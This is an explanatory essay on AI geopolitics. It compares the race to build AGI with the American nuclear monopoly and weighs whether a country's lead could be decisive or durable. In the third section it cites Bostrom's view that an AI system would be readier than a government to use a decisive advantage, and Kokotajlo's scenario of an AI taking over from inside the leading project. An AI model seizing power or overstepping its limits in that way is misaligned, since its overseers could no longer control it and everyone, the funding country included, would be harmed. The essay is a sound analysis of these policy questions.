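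Despite the American nuclear monopoly, the Soviet Union supported a communist coup in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 and blockaded Berlin that June (Ford Library Museum timeline). These events led European countries to ask for the alliance that became NATO in April 1949. Those countries evidently did not think the American bomb protected them well enough without a formal promise.

Historians disagree about how much the United States gained. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* calls the strategy futile. Truman expected a great geopolitical advantage, but Stalin saw the bombing of Japan as a move against the Soviet Union and reacted with hostility. Gar Alperovitz argued in 1965 that impressing the Soviets was a reason for using the bomb on Japan. *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* considers this thesis overstated but accepts that the motive was real.

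The bomb may have brought a larger gain by limiting what Stalin dared to do, even without an explicit threat. The Soviet Union did not invade Western Europe during the monopoly, but it was also recovering from a devastating war, so nobody can show how much of this restraint was due to the bomb.

Aschenbrenner credits America's nuclear lead with a more lasting success, a deal in which the United States offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology if they agreed not to build weapons. But the main treaty owed more to the two superpowers' shared interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons than to America's lead. It opened for signature in 1968, 19 years after the American monopoly ended, and the Soviet Union was one of its sponsors.

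Bostrom thinks an AI system would be more likely than a government to use a decisive advantage. Governments are usually unwilling to risk everything they have for an even chance of doubling it, and they worry about public opinion and splits among their supporters. A single AI system might have none of these concerns. Kokotajlo was also thinking mainly of an AI that took over from inside the leading project, in which case the country that paid for the project would be one of the losers.

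### Why a decisive lead may be hard to get

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the first country to build AGI would automatically gain a decisive advantage. They argue that dominance may depend on the size of the lead. If AI ability came in numbered levels, level 30 might be enough to dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. Supporters of a race often assume instead that reaching a certain level lets a country dominate everyone below it. If the size of the lead matters, the leader would have to get many levels ahead, and they expect theft, copying and sabotage to prevent that.

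They also question whether rapid self-improvement would help. The faster AI develops, the less time its owner has to make sure it is under control. Dubach also points out in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that the case for a national project depends on the AI remaining controllable. A country that lost control of its AI would have no advantage to use.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) questions whether governments that drop safety rules to gain speed can make a temporary lead permanent. Supporters of this strategy expect the huge cost of data centers, limits on chip exports, and customers' reluctance to change software to keep rivals behind. Abiri responds that the United States already had about ten times China's AI computing power and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion, yet its lead on tests almost disappeared.

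| Measure | Earlier American lead over China | Later lead |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers | 9.3%, January 2024 | 1.7%, February 2025 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 17.5 points, end of 2023 | 0.3 points, end of 2024 |
| MATH, competition mathematics | 24.3 points, end of 2023 | 1.6 points, end of 2024 |

Abiri attributes this to cheaper computing, published models, security breaches and researchers who change jobs. In 2022, 47% of top AI researchers had done their undergraduate degrees in China.

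These figures understate how durable the lead has been, partly because MMLU and MATH scores have a ceiling. The figures also end in early 2025, around when the gap between open and closed models was smallest, according to one later analysis.

Models with similar overall scores can also differ greatly on particular tasks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a joint British and American security test of Kimi K3, in which models tried to exploit 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs programs inside Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 got a partial score of 32%, but it never achieved the most serious result, running any code it chose. The best closed models averaged 20 successes out of 41. Testers had switched off those models' safeguards, so ordinary users could not have done the same, but a government with access to the unrestricted versions might.

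The strongest reply to Abiri is that computing power, unlike a model, can't be leaked. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run leading models. If the United States has ten times as much as China, then even if China steals the best American model, it can run only about a tenth as many copies. That is a serious handicap if the advantage comes from running millions of automated researchers.

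If AI research also speeds up, the gap in ability can widen even when the lag in months does not, as in Gan's model. Bostrom likewise argues that a project that begins improving rapidly slightly after the leader does might still be far weaker when the leader reaches superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that better algorithms could produce large leads in this way, and that AI might help companies protect their secrets. They show that a decisive lead is far from automatic, but they do not rule one out.

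### What rivals would do

A rival that sees a lead forming can try to overtake the leader. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model this decision as a game between two countries. The numbers in the game are meant only to rank the results for each country, with higher numbers for better results.

| Choice | If the rival does not race | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Race, according to supporters of racing | 4 | 2 |
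| Do not race, according to supporters of racing | 3 | 0 |
| Race, as the authors see it | 3 | 1 |
| Do not race, as the authors see it | 3 | 0 |

The paper lowers the value of racing, arguing that it makes disaster more likely and victory less rewarding, and concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But even with the paper's numbers, a country never does worse by racing, and it does better by racing if its rival races. The conclusion therefore depends on a further argument, that holding back makes a rival less likely to race. The paper cites a 2025 review that found no good evidence that China was then racing to AGI. Aschenbrenner expects China to make an all-out effort once its leaders understand what is at stake, and notes that in ten years China built about as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total.

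Aschenbrenner and his critics mostly agree that stealing AI technology takes fewer resources than racing to develop it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five can stop a determined attack by a major state. They doubt that anyone could reach level four or five within a few months. Aschenbrenner warns that a country that stole an automated AI researcher could start rapidly improving its own AI, and might overtake the leader by taking less care.

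Rivals could also threaten to destroy the project. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed that states deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening secret sabotage and cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centers. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Such threats could slow the largest projects, but probably not permanently, because better chips and algorithms would eventually let a country train dangerous models without a huge data center. The threats could also become more dangerous as security improved. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if sabotage no longer worked, a rival would have only missiles left, and it might fire them at a data center because of faulty intelligence.

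The remaining choice is to negotiate. Kokotajlo, who argued in 2019 that one project could gain a decisive advantage, is now trying to prevent that outcome. In July 2026 he and five co-authors proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, requiring more openness from AI companies, and spreading power among more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Under their plan, "AI 2040", the United States and China would show each other much of their AI research so that neither fears the other is secretly racing ahead, as a Lawfare podcast explains.

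Aschenbrenner considers such a treaty fanciful. A country that broke it could gain a decisive advantage within months, so each side would fear that the other was about to cheat. Better verification would reduce this fear, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that few concrete proposals exist for enforcing an agreement.

### What a short lead can still buy

A leader can use a short lead for purposes other than domination. Aschenbrenner suggests using part of it for safety, for example by pausing for six months to check that a new system is under control. If the rival keeps its pace during the pause, a two-year lead would shrink to 18 months, a seven-month lead would shrink to one month, and a leader with a two-month lead would fall behind.

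A lead also gives defenders time to repair weaknesses before attackers have the same tools, which was Anthropic's reason for giving Mythos Preview to selected organizations first. In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner recommends using superintelligence the same way to protect infrastructure and government systems. The benefit depends on how fast people can make the repairs. An organization that fixes a tenth of its remaining flaws each month would still have more than half of its original flaws after six months. Woodward and Rogoyski think AI may already be finding flaws faster than organizations can fix them.

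Control over access is another source of power. In June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to obtain licenses before providing its two most advanced models to any foreigner, including those living in America. The company could not quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it withdrew the models worldwide. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost them without warning. A government with this power could promise reliable access in return for concessions, but each cutoff gives its allies a reason to switch to Chinese open-weight models or build their own.

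A leader can also bargain over the technology itself, but its rival knows that the lead may not last. To get a lasting agreement, the leader has to offer terms that the rival prefers to catching up. The Baruch Plan did not offer the Soviet Union such terms, and the Soviets had their own bomb three years after the United States proposed it.
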